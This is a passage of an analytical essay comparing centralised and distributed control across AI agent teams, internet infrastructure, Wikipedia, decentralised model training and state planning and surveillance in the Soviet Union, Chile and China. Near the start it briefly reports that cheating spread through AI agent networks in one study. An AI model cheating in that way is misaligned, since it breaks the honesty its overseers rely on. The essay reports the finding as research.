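These experiments do not show that distributing intelligence generally makes it cleverer or safer, which is what advocates of a global brain hope. Distributed teams did about as well as centralised ones in Kim's study and usually worse in Paliskara's, and cheating spread through Vaid's networks with nobody in charge. But the results do not justify a centralised controller, because a coordinator can often help without seeing everything or giving orders.

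Sometimes a team of agents with a published plan does not need a leader. In Paliskara's experiment with a queue of software changes, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81 per cent of the possible value, compared with 92 per cent for the coordinator. The teams reached 97 per cent when they had a lead agent and everyone knew the order of priority, and did about as well when they knew the order but had no lead.

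Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, found a similar benefit in programming teams of up to five agents. When the researchers assigned tasks in advance, teams typically worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. Teams that chose their own tasks were slower than a single agent, and their code failed 19 tests, compared with 4, partly because agents overwrote each other's files. But they lost less time waiting for slow members, because any agent could take over unfinished work.

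A plan can be very simple. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine identical agents who all saw the same record and tended to make the same choices. With one model, the groups completed 6 of 8 jobs on average. When each agent received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, although nobody told the agents what to do. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. (One of the other models did not benefit at all.)

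A rule enforced by software can also help when putting one agent in charge does not. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had gone wrong with Opus 5. Trying again without changes satisfied the user's request in 45 per cent of cases, and letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference. When the software blocked each order until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73 per cent.

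*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) is the clearest test of whether it helps to let one agent give orders to the others. Teams of five agents wrote reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager who could only comment and once with a manager who could order up to two revisions. AI judges found the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment, scoring them 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62. The power to order revisions increased the amount of text the models processed by half, and the revised drafts mostly contained more words like "may" and "could". Two human readers showed no reliable preference, so the safest conclusion is that the extra processing brought no visible benefit. Agachan and colleagues suggest that the power to order revisions would be worth having where a manager can check the work against facts.

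Some coordinators did need real power. Srinivasan's safety lead could change anybody's files, and the safety specification achieved much less without a safety lead. In Paliskara's computing scenarios, an "advisory" lead also improved the results, but the users had told their agents to follow the lead's decisions, so this lead was in command too. Still, the safety lead's power was limited to one program and one purpose, unlike a Big Brother's.

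As in the experiments with people, researchers built every team and could stop it, even if it had no leader. A company that runs thousands of its own agents has similar control and could appoint a safety lead at any time. On the open internet, where agents belong to many owners and Schneider's megasystems interact, the owners would first have to agree on who could appoint one.

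## Observations of the internet, Wikipedia and AI services

The organisations that own the internet's parts have never agreed on a leader, and most of the time they don't need one. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separate networks owned by phone companies, universities, governments and others. Each owner decides which networks to connect to and whose traffic to carry. The owners find routes with the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), a common format for telling neighbouring networks which addresses a network can reach.

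Suppose a university in Lisbon joins the internet. Its network announces its addresses to its neighbours. Each network that passes the announcement on adds its own number, so the announcement lists the networks along the way. A network in Osaka may receive one announcement listing three networks and another listing five. It usually uses the shorter route, unless its owner's contracts make the longer one cheaper. It passes every message for the university to the neighbour that sent the announcement for that route. If a cable breaks, the networks beside it withdraw their announcements, and the others switch to another route, usually within minutes. No network needs a map of the whole internet, and none can order another to carry its traffic.

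Internet routing is among the closest planetary-scale systems to the global brain Heylighen describes, though it only delivers messages. Its weakness is that networks largely accept each other's route announcements on trust. In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom announced a false route to some of YouTube's addresses, intending it only for its own customers. Its provider in Hong Kong passed the announcement on, and for about two hours much of the world's YouTube traffic went to Pakistan and was lost. Many networks now check announcements against signed records of who holds which addresses. Five regional registries issue those records, so this added security depends on a little central authority.

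### Names, cables and clouds

Computers use the domain name system (DNS), a layered directory, to turn names such as wikipedia.org into numerical addresses. The top layer, the root, lists which servers hold the records for each ending, such as .org or .ru. Twelve organisations run root servers at more than a thousand sites, and other computers store the answers for up to two days, so losing a few sites has little effect.

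But all these servers have the same file, and ICANN, a Californian non-profit, manages its contents. This is close to Wells's plan for an encyclopaedia with many copies and one editorial office. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the file. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. The refusal was probably wise, but one organisation still made the decision.

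In *Wiring the global brain*, Peters (2019) calls the theory of the global brain incomplete because it leaves out who owns the infrastructure. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that crosses oceans. Consortia of phone companies used to build them, but the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had grown eightfold in five years, and these companies already used more than half of all international bandwidth. Peters concludes that cable owners "will govern the internet". This overstates their power, because although an owner can raise prices or refuse a customer, there were already close to 400 cables, and encryption stops the owner from reading most of the traffic. Still, he is right that a few firms can control the infrastructure of a network even if its content is free.

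The same firms rent out computers. According to figures Peters quotes, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had close to 65 per cent of the cloud storage market. Two failures in the autumn of 2025 showed how much now depends on companies like these.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services, or AWS, groups its data centres into regions, and its region in northern Virginia is one of the busiest. Many of Amazon's other services there use a database called DynamoDB to keep track of their work. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the DNS, and Amazon must constantly update the addresses behind that name as machines fail or join.

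AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what went wrong. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new list of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and put the latest list into effect. Amazon used three so that the system would keep working if one failed.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the list, a second Enactor had applied a much newer one. The old list therefore replaced the new one. The second Enactor then cleaned up by deleting very old lists, including the one that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's name with no addresses, and the automatic system could not repair the record. The fault could occur only because two Enactors were working at once, an arrangement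 intended as a precaution against failure.

Engineers restored the record by hand in under three hours, but by then the failure had spread to other systems. Amazon's system for managing its physical servers uses DynamoDB to renew a lease on each server every few minutes. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that they expired before it could finish, and its new attempts lengthened the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this and eventually restarted parts of the system. Customers could not reliably start new machines until the next afternoon. Meanwhile, automatic health checks removed working equipment from service because its network settings had not yet arrived. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

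Some of the damage reached other continents. For an hour and a half, some customers of Amazon's Redshift data service could not run queries with their usual credentials in any region, because a defect made the service rely on a computer in Virginia. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was also crippled for hours. Signal encrypts its messages so that Amazon can't read them, but its users still depended on Amazon.

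Customers who had replicated their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although the copies fell behind. After the outage, Amazon sensibly turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. This shows that one company can change how its data centres around the world work, all at once.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network of computers that sit between websites and their visitors. The computers store copies of pages close to visitors and filter out attacks. About a fifth of all websites use the network.

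At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, an engineer's change let users of a Cloudflare database see more of its tables. A program that regularly queried that database for a list of columns then got many of them twice (Cloudflare, 2025). The program used the list to build a file, normally of about 60 traits, that helps tell bots from people. The duplicates pushed the file past the limit of 200 traits set by the software on Cloudflare's machines. Cloudflare sends this file to its entire network every few minutes so that it can respond quickly to new kinds of bot. When the oversized file arrived, the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

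At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had the new permissions and the file sent out every five minutes could be good or bad. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially because the company's status page, which runs on other firms' computers, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad file after about three hours and sent out an old one. Most traffic was back by 14:30, and everything worked again by 17:06, nearly six hours after the trouble began. ThousandEyes, a service that monitors the internet, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

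Unplugging the machines in Cloudflare's network one at a time would have shown that the network could run without any one of them. But the machines failed together because they all received the same file, so their errors had a correlation close to 1. To find out whether a system depends on a single part, we therefore have to count shared instructions, and the people who send them, as parts.

Cloudflare's planned repairs include checking its own files as strictly as its customers' and adding more "global kill switches" for features. The switches would let it stop a fault faster by giving more power to whoever controls them. Amazon, by contrast, plans to limit how much equipment one automatic check can remove, which would reduce the power of a central mechanism.

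Neither company directs what its customers publish, but each can refuse to serve them. In 2017 Cloudflare dropped a neo-Nazi website. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told employees that he had done it because he woke up in a bad mood, and added that nobody should have that power.

### How Wikipedia settles a date

Wikipedia has no chief editor. Suppose a reader changes the year of construction in the English edition's article on a lighthouse from 1846 to 1864. Before the edit is saved, a filter checks it against volunteer-written patterns of known abuse and can reject it. Once the edit is public, ClueBot NG, another program run by volunteers, estimates the probability that it is vandalism and reverts it within seconds if the estimate is high enough. ClueBot NG learned from edits that people had labelled good or bad. Its operators set a cautious threshold for reverting edits, so it lets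 a plausible change of date through.

A volunteer who keeps the lighthouse on her watchlist then sees the edit, finds 1846 in a book and changes the year back. If the reader insists, the two are supposed to argue on the article's discussion page, and neither may undo the other's work more than three times in a day. If they can't agree, they can invite other editors to comment, and somebody who took no part in the discussion weighs the arguments and announces the result. An administrator can lock the page or block a person who breaks the rules. Editors also elect an Arbitration Committee, which ranks above the administrators and handles the most stubborn conflicts, but it judges only how people behaved and leaves the editors to settle the date.

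This is stigmergy with courts. Most edits need nobody's permission, but where traces conflict, some people have more power than others.

This power is concentrated among a small share of Wikipedia's users. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Wikipedia, estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that there are about 1.5 billion monthly readers and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. It counts devices as readers, so a person with a phone and a laptop counts twice. Editors also contribute very unequally. In 2007, Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues at the University of Minnesota found that a thousandth of the English edition's editors had written 44 per cent of the words readers saw.

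In 2014, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used the complete records of 683 wikis to test whether wikis turn into oligarchies as they grow. The sociologist Robert Michels had claimed a century earlier that every democratic organisation does, because its leaders gain skills and contacts that help them stay in charge. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones undid more of the work of experienced contributors who weren't vandals. This supports Michels's claim, but the wikis came from Wikia, a commercial host best known for fan sites, and most were far smaller than Wikipedia, with fewer rules to restrain administrators. In its plan, the Wikimedia Foundation says only that Wikipedia's most active administrators are not "replenishing at the rate needed", which fits the pattern but could also mean that few people want the job.

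Early Wikipedia administrators can become hubs of authority without anyone planning it, much as early pages become hubs of links. They still lack most of a controller's power because they cannot tell volunteers what to write.

The Wikimedia Foundation owns Wikipedia's servers and could control the site centrally. It tried to do so in 2019, when it banned Fram, an experienced administrator, from the English edition for a year without publishing its evidence. Another administrator lifted the ban, about twenty administrators resigned in protest, and the Foundation handed the case to the Arbitration Committee, which ended the ban. The Foundation could have enforced the ban, but it would have risked losing the volunteers who write and maintain the encyclopedia.

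Volunteers who leave Wikipedia can also take a copy of it, because the licence lets anyone copy its content. Pew Research Center (2026) counted over 66 million articles in all languages in December 2025, and the text, pictures and other files took up roughly 775 terabytes, which a few dozen large hard drives can hold. In 2002, many of the Spanish edition's contributors left to start a rival, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements, which it never has. But a rival that copied the text would not automatically gain Wikipedia's readers, who mostly arrive through other organisations' websites.

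### Where Wikipedia's readers went

The Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90 per cent of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google. Pew Research Center reports that people viewed Wikipedia's articles about 508 million times a day over the past decade. Bots added more than 88 billion views in 2025, nearly half as many as people make in an average year.

In October 2025, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation said that human page views on Wikipedia over the previous few months were about 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024 (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). He blamed generative AI and social media, "especially with search engines providing answers directly to searchers". The Foundation found the drop only after it improved its bot detection and learned that many apparently human visitors, mostly from Brazil, were bots. In its 2026–27 plan, it calls the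 loss of Google traffic structural. Datta (2026) explains in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* that one of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10 per cent by the end of December 2026.

An article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), cites a larger and longer decline. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that monthly visits fell by more than 1.1 billion, or 23 per cent, between 2022 and 2025. The writer doubts that AI summaries are the main reason and suspects a generational change in habits. The timing partly supports him, since Google did not show its AI answers to everyone in the United States until May 2024.

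*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best evidence on how Google's AI answers affect visits to Wikipedia. Google introduced the answers in America well before Germany and France. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore compared visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about half a million articles, before and after May 2024. A topic that became less popular should have lost readers in both languages. The English versions lost 5.45 per cent more visits than the German ones, and a similar comparison with French gave 4.82 per cent. This amounts to roughly 100 million visits a month.

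Only about 40 per cent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed AI answers for only some searches, so the effect on people who saw them was probably larger. But the data end in December 2024, so we can't tell from them how much of the later decline has the same cause. The Foundation and the sceptic could both be right on this evidence, because AI answers clearly took some readers away and Wikipedia was losing others anyway.

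The Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The evidence for this is mixed. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies in which people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, after ChatGPT appeared. They also cite a study in which Google's AI answers, which often link to Reddit, increased the number of comments there. So far, there is only weak evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia.

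The Wikimedia Foundation has some power over AI companies because they need Wikipedia's articles. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation charges firms such as Google and Meta for heavy use and slows down some of the programs that copy its pages.

### Millions of writers and a few models

In October 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and Google said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users. The two numbers can't be added because they cover different periods and many people use both. Still, a large share of people online now get answers from two companies' models.

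AI models learned from text written by millions of people, so the source of the knowledge is as dispersed as ever, but it reaches readers differently. Ten years ago, someone who searched for information about a lighthouse got a page of links and could compare several. On Wikipedia, she could also see who had written each sentence. An AI service gives her one answer composed from many sources.

A reader who notices a mistake on a wiki, such as a wrong year, can correct it for everyone, and the encyclopaedia improves through these corrections. A user who finds the same mistake in a chatbot's answer can tell the chatbot, but the next person to ask won't see her correction. The company that runs the AI service decides whether complaints ever affect the model, so one owner now controls whether users can change what later users find.

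The company can also see what people ask, unless it has promised not to look, and it can change the model for all its users overnight. This gives it more influence than Google had when it only ranked pages, but the model still only offers advice. People can ignore it, ask a rival's model, or run a freely available one on their own computer. The danger is closer to that of the central guesser in Becker's networks, whose mistakes spread to everyone else, than to Big Brother's control.

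### Ten thousand workers and one owner

A single company can also own a collective whose thinking is distributed across many parts. In September 2026, OpenAI used one to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work.

OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. It divided copies of an unreleased model into groups. Agents could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions, and others to prove that they don't.

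Other agents worked on easier problems. About 100 of them took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down with no outside force. This convinced OpenAI that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so it moved agents there from the others and gave them the Euler result. It also used its programming tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and it switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. Another model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that a computer could check.

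The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They wrote around 48,000 tokens, about half the length of a novel, for every message they sent, so, like human mathematicians, they mostly worked by themselves and shared a small part of what they did.

The thinking was distributed, since no one agent could have written more than a small fraction of those 130 billion tokens. But oversight and control were centralised. OpenAI owned every agent, chose the problems, monitored the work, moved the agents around and decided which ideas each group would receive, and it could have stopped the run at any time.

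The run does not establish how much the collective contributed. OpenAI doesn't describe how agents within a group divided the work, so some of them may have acted as managers. It also reports no comparison with a single agent using the same computing power, and the model was improving during the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' method to earlier work by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow.

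Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, or a few hundred dollars per agent. A university could perhaps raise that sum, but it could not have used the model because OpenAI had not released it.

### Training on other people's machines

Some developers train models on computers that belong to many different people, to avoid relying on a single owner. The largest companies also spread training across distant sites, so the computers' locations alone don't show who controls them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer might spread a training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, mainly to find enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet "with no centralised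 point of control".

The main obstacle for a community is the slow speed of ordinary internet connections. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, in many small steps, and the computers in a data centre share their results after each step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model as large as DeepSeek's v3 this way over a typical home connection would take 5,000 years.

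*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way round this, used in what was then the largest run of its kind. Each participant had a complete copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps on its own share of the text. It then worked out how far each weight had moved and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, coarsely rounded. It kept the rest and added them to later rounds. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Everyone then downloaded the others' changes, averaged them and started the next round from the same point.

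Anyone with the right equipment could join, so the project also needed a defence against cheats. A program called the validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text. If the changes helped less with the text assigned to the participant than with other text, the participant had probably copied somebody else's work and got a negative score. The validator picked the contributions for each round, and the software scaled them so that no single one could dominate the average.

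Lidin and colleagues compared the result with two earlier internet runs, which admitted only approved participants, and with a model that Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25%.

| | Weights (billions) | Training text (trillions of tokens) | Trained | MMLU |
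|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1.0 | Over the internet | 32.7 |
| Consilience | 40 | 1.2 | Over the internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1.1 | Over the internet | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 | 2.0 | In data centres | 65.6 |

A community can match a company's model from three years earlier. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4.

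The computation used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. At these rates, internet training would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because an enormous number of machines would have to join. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, had enough computing power at its peak to train a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. Bitcoin's network has drawn in equipment worth about 30 billion dollars, but it pays its participants.

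Covenant-72B also had more central parts than its map suggests. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The validator determined whose work counted. All the changes travelled through Cloudflare's storage. Lidin and colleagues chose the training text, adjusted the pace of learning when progress slowed, and did the final training themselves. Their control over the model ended when they published the weights, because anyone can now copy and change it.

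A smaller run came closer to Heylighen's idea. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics processors, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights in 40 days, alongside a few machines run by the operators. Each machine held only part of the model, and no one ever had all of it. The system works only if its members cooperate, so nobody could take the model and use it alone. The model would also be easier to lose than Covenant-72B, because if everyone who held one particular part left, the remaining parts could not produce an answer.

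## The record of central planning and mass surveillance

Several governments have tried to build a system in which one office gathers everyone's information and gives the orders, the opposite of Agora. The Soviet Union tried it with a whole economy, Chile with its nationalised factories, and China with the people of Xinjiang. Each office relied on people far away to report what was happening and carry out its orders, and those people often had reasons not to.

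### How Soviet factories reported

On paper, Soviet planning was a feedback loop between the central planners and the factories. The Communist Party's leaders chose priorities, and the State Planning Committee (Gosplan) turned them into targets for each ministry. The ministries divided the targets among their factories, which sent back requests for materials. Gosplan adjusted the figures until supplies matched needs, and the factories then reported their output back through the ministries.

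Officials often amended the plans and factories rarely fulfilled them, according to *The Wheels of A Command Economy*, a study of how the Soviet state allocated vehicles. Managers had good reasons for evading their plans and asking for more resources than they needed. Suppose a shoe factory can make 120,000 pairs a year and its target is 100,000. If the director makes all 120,000, he gets a bonus, but next year's target will probably rise to 120,000. If he makes 102,000, he gets much the same bonus and keeps an easy target. He also has good reason to hoard leather in case next year's delivery fails.

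Targets distorted what factories made as well as what they reported. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that the country's chandeliers were getting heavier because planners measured their production in tonnes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported millions of tonnes of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

Planners who doubted a figure often had nothing to check it against. In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison describes secrecy between Soviet government departments as strict as the secrecy that hid the state from the public. Gregory and Harrison (2005) conclude in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, from research in Stalin-era archives, that even Stalin faced limits on what he could achieve.

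This does not quite bear out Heylighen's claim, on Principia Cybernetica Web, that the Soviet system lacked feedback. Factories reported constantly, and planners used each year's results to set the next year's targets, which is feedback in the cybernetic sense. Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, notes that feedback already had a formal place in the official description of the Soviet Union as a "socialist democracy", in which rulers and masses responded to each other.

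The planners mainly lacked feedback from people who had no reason to mislead them. When a shopper leaves an ugly pair of shoes on the shelf, the shoemaker gets feedback that no manager can falsify. But until a reform in 1965, a Soviet factory generally met its target by making the shoes, whether or not anybody bought them. Heylighen's point therefore holds in a narrower form: feedback becomes unreliable when it will be used to judge the people who supply it.

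### The network that the ministries would not share

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, thought computers could rescue the planners. According to *The Soviet web* (Reynolds, 2017), about three million officials were trying to keep track of the economy by 1960, and forecasters expected that within 20 years the job would need as many people as the entire workforce. Glushkov proposed the All-State Automated System, or OGAS, which would connect some 20,000 computers at factories and other production sites, through hundreds of regional centres, to a hub in Moscow. He expected it to take 30 years, 300,000 operators and 20 billion roubles.

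OGAS was less centralised than this sounds. Benjamin Peters, the media historian who wrote the 2012 article and later a book on the project, told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that the network would have let any two authorised points communicate directly. Moscow would still have been in command. In terms of the four questions, the parts would have been spread out and many people could have looked up information, but one office would have set the plan.

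In 1970 Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The two leaders whose support he expected, Leonid Brezhnev and Aleksei Kosygin, were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, pushed through a counterproposal that let production centres have computers but did not connect them. Peters calls the outcome "neither fully rejected nor approved", as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. Glushkov kept campaigning until he died in 1982, but nobody built the network.

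Peters blames rivalry inside the state. According to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*, the ministries opposed OGAS, as did Gosplan and the Central Statistical Administration, which both feared losing influence. An official whose importance comes from knowing what others don't has little to gain from a shared database. Peters calls the Soviet state a field of "decentralized fiefdoms" and contrasts it with the United States, where government money and cooperation between researchers produced ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the introduction to his book, which appears in e-flux's *How Not to Network a Nation*, he concludes that the first such networks developed "among cooperative capitalists, not among competitive socialists".

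A reviewer for Furtherfield objects that Peters uses OGAS to make the Soviet Union look too corrupt for progress, and there were other obstacles. In *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), the historian Slava Gerovitch describes a severe shortage of computers. Lithuania had nine in 1968. The Moscow institute responsible for computerised planning got its first in 1967 and, having no building of its own, installed it in a local school. But rivalry made the shortage worse, because organisations that had a computer refused to share it.

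Even a working network would have had to fit the rest of the system. A factory manager quoted in Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) said he could not accept a more efficient allocation of pipe orders because the state gave him a larger wage fund for narrow pipes than for wide ones. Changing his orders would have disrupted his workers' pay. "The entire management system would have to be reformed," he said.

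This history is weak evidence against computerised planning, because nobody tried it on a national scale. It is stronger evidence that the Soviet centre had less control than Heylighen's "rigid, mechanical, top-down" picture suggests, since its own ministries could block a plan to supply it with information. OGAS would also have left directors' incentives to misreport in place. A director who hid a fifth of his capacity on paper could have entered the same false figure into a computer, and faster reporting would not have corrected it.

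### Chile's warning lights

Chile's government tried to avoid the Soviet planners' overload by asking for less information. After the socialist Salvador Allende became president in 1970, the state took over companies faster than it could learn to run them. Fernando Flores, an engineer at the state development agency CORFO, asked the British cybernetician Stafford Beer for help. They built Project Cybersyn between 1971 and 1973, and *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) tells its history.

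Beer wanted factories to solve their own problems and the government to hear only about the ones they couldn't solve. This was his way of dealing with Ashby's law, since the factories would handle most disturbances themselves. Engineers visited the plants and chose about five indicators for each, such as energy or raw material use. They also treated the share of workers absent as a measure of "social unease". Firms sent their figures daily to a single mainframe computer in Santiago by telex, a network of machines that transmit typed messages. A hundred plants with five indicators each would send only 500 numbers a day.

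Software then compared each figure with earlier ones to estimate whether a change was a brief anomaly, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend. If a mill's yarn output fell sharply, the software would at first warn only the mill's government-appointed manager, who might have a week to repair his machines. If output had not recovered by then, the warning would go to the textile industry's committee, and after that to CORFO's managers. The hardest cases would go to senior officials in a control room with seven chairs and walls of projected charts.

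The delay before each warning moved upwards determined how much freedom a factory had. The engineers set this delay for each firm, which Beer called "designing freedom". But the computer in Santiago had the figures from the first day, and the staff could see them. The delay only restricted whom the staff would tell, so the factories' independence relied on the restraint of people at the centre.

Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the numbers every afternoon and, contrary to the design, sent the results to CORFO without first notifying the factories' managers. By May 1973 the system included about 27 per cent of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue. The control room never became operational, and a planned simulator of the whole economy remained an experiment.

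The telex network was the important part. In October 1972 some 40,000 truck drivers went on strike, which opponents of the government hoped would halt the economy. Officials in an emergency centre exchanged about 2,000 telex messages a day with people around the country, who reported which roads were open and where fuel and food were short. A CORFO official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal to the government.

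During the strike, the centre relayed information as much as it gave orders. It relied on reports from hundreds of people to decide where to send trucks, and the drivers could have refused to go. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that during a second strike, in August 1973, the network again located trucks and open roads but could not stop opponents from attacking the vehicles. The following month, the armed forces overthrew Allende. Soldiers tried and failed to understand the system, then dismantled the control room.

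Beer wanted workers to help model their own factories and to use Cybersyn's control room, which he equipped with large buttons so that nobody needed to type. He had reserved the top level of the design for the president, but when he showed it to Allende, Allende replied, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). But Medina found that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never heard of the system. One member of the team wrote to Beer in 1973 that he hadn't met a single manager who was motivated by the central idea, and that managers accepted the work as a better tool for traditional management.

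In January 1973 a Chilean news magazine described the project as Mr Beer's "Big Brother". This was an exaggeration, because a few daily figures about yarn and energy reveal little about anyone's private life. But the critics were right that someone could use the tools without the ideals behind them. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited Beer to build similar systems, and he warned that parts of his invention could become "instruments of oppression" if a government adopted them without the rest.

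### Xinjiang's police app

The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang used warnings sent upwards for a much darker purpose. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines information about the region's people and picks out those for the police to investigate. Human Rights Watch (2019) obtained the mobile app that officials use to connect to the platform and had the app reverse-engineered to find out what it did.

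The platform traces people through their phones, cars and identity cards, and receives data from checkpoints and petrol stations. Officials use the app to add details such as the colour of a person's car and their exact height. The platform singles out 36 types of people for attention, including those who seldom talk to their neighbours and those who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Officers also search phones for 51 tools they treat as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

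Suppose a woman uses more electricity than usual. The platform sends an alert, and an officer has to visit her and record an explanation, such as a new appliance. If the explanation doesn't convince him, he can recommend further investigation. She may then lose the right to leave her district, or be sent to a camp. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that up to a million people were in "political education" camps.

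Investigations often led to detention. According to a government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to camps and arrested another 706.

This is close to a Big Brother system, yet it needed a great many local agents. In December 2017 the authorities sent more than a million officials to spend a week in people's homes, about one for every 13 of the region's Turkic Muslims. The centre did not trust these agents either. The app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks and lets their superiors check on them, which addresses the weakness that Soviet planners never overcame.

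### Social credit

China's social credit system is better known abroad than the IJOP but much less unified. The state does not give every citizen a single national score, although many foreign accounts say it does. After the government announced a plan for the system in 2014, ministries, courts and cities built separate schemes under the same name, many of them aimed at companies.

The most forceful part of China's social credit system is the courts' blacklist of people who fail to obey a judgment, typically by not paying a debt. People on it can't buy plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. The city of Rongcheng gave its residents scores, starting at 1,000 points, but a score no longer applied once a resident moved away. In 2020 the central government told local officials to stop adding penalties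 that had no basis in law.

Vincent Brussee's 2023 book on the social credit system is subtitled *The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire*. As with OGAS, agencies guarded their data and built systems to suit their own needs. Fragmented records can still restrict people's lives, since a debtor can be barred from trains even if no office holds a complete file on her. But despite its power and modern computers, the Chinese Communist Party had not managed in a decade to merge its own departments' records. In March 2025 it issued new guidelines for a more unified system.

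### What AI changes for a central watcher

Chinese censorship also depends on many separate organisations. The government requires internet companies to keep forbidden material off their services but leaves much of the detail to them. In 2017 researchers at the Citizen Lab in Toronto collected more than 180,000 banned keywords from Chinese mobile games. The lists overlapped very little, so the companies had probably written their own.

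People can easily evade keyword filters with puns and allusions, but language models can often recognise these. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked collection of 133,000 examples for a model that finds politically sensitive posts. One example contained the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", about followers who desert a fallen leader, which a keyword filter could not block without also blocking many harmless posts about trees.

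*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship. Companies still hire human reviewers to supply the political judgement that the software lacks. The study also describes AI in police surveillance, courts and prisons, and models that monitor opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. In November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on using AI and other tools to control the internet, according to European Values' *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

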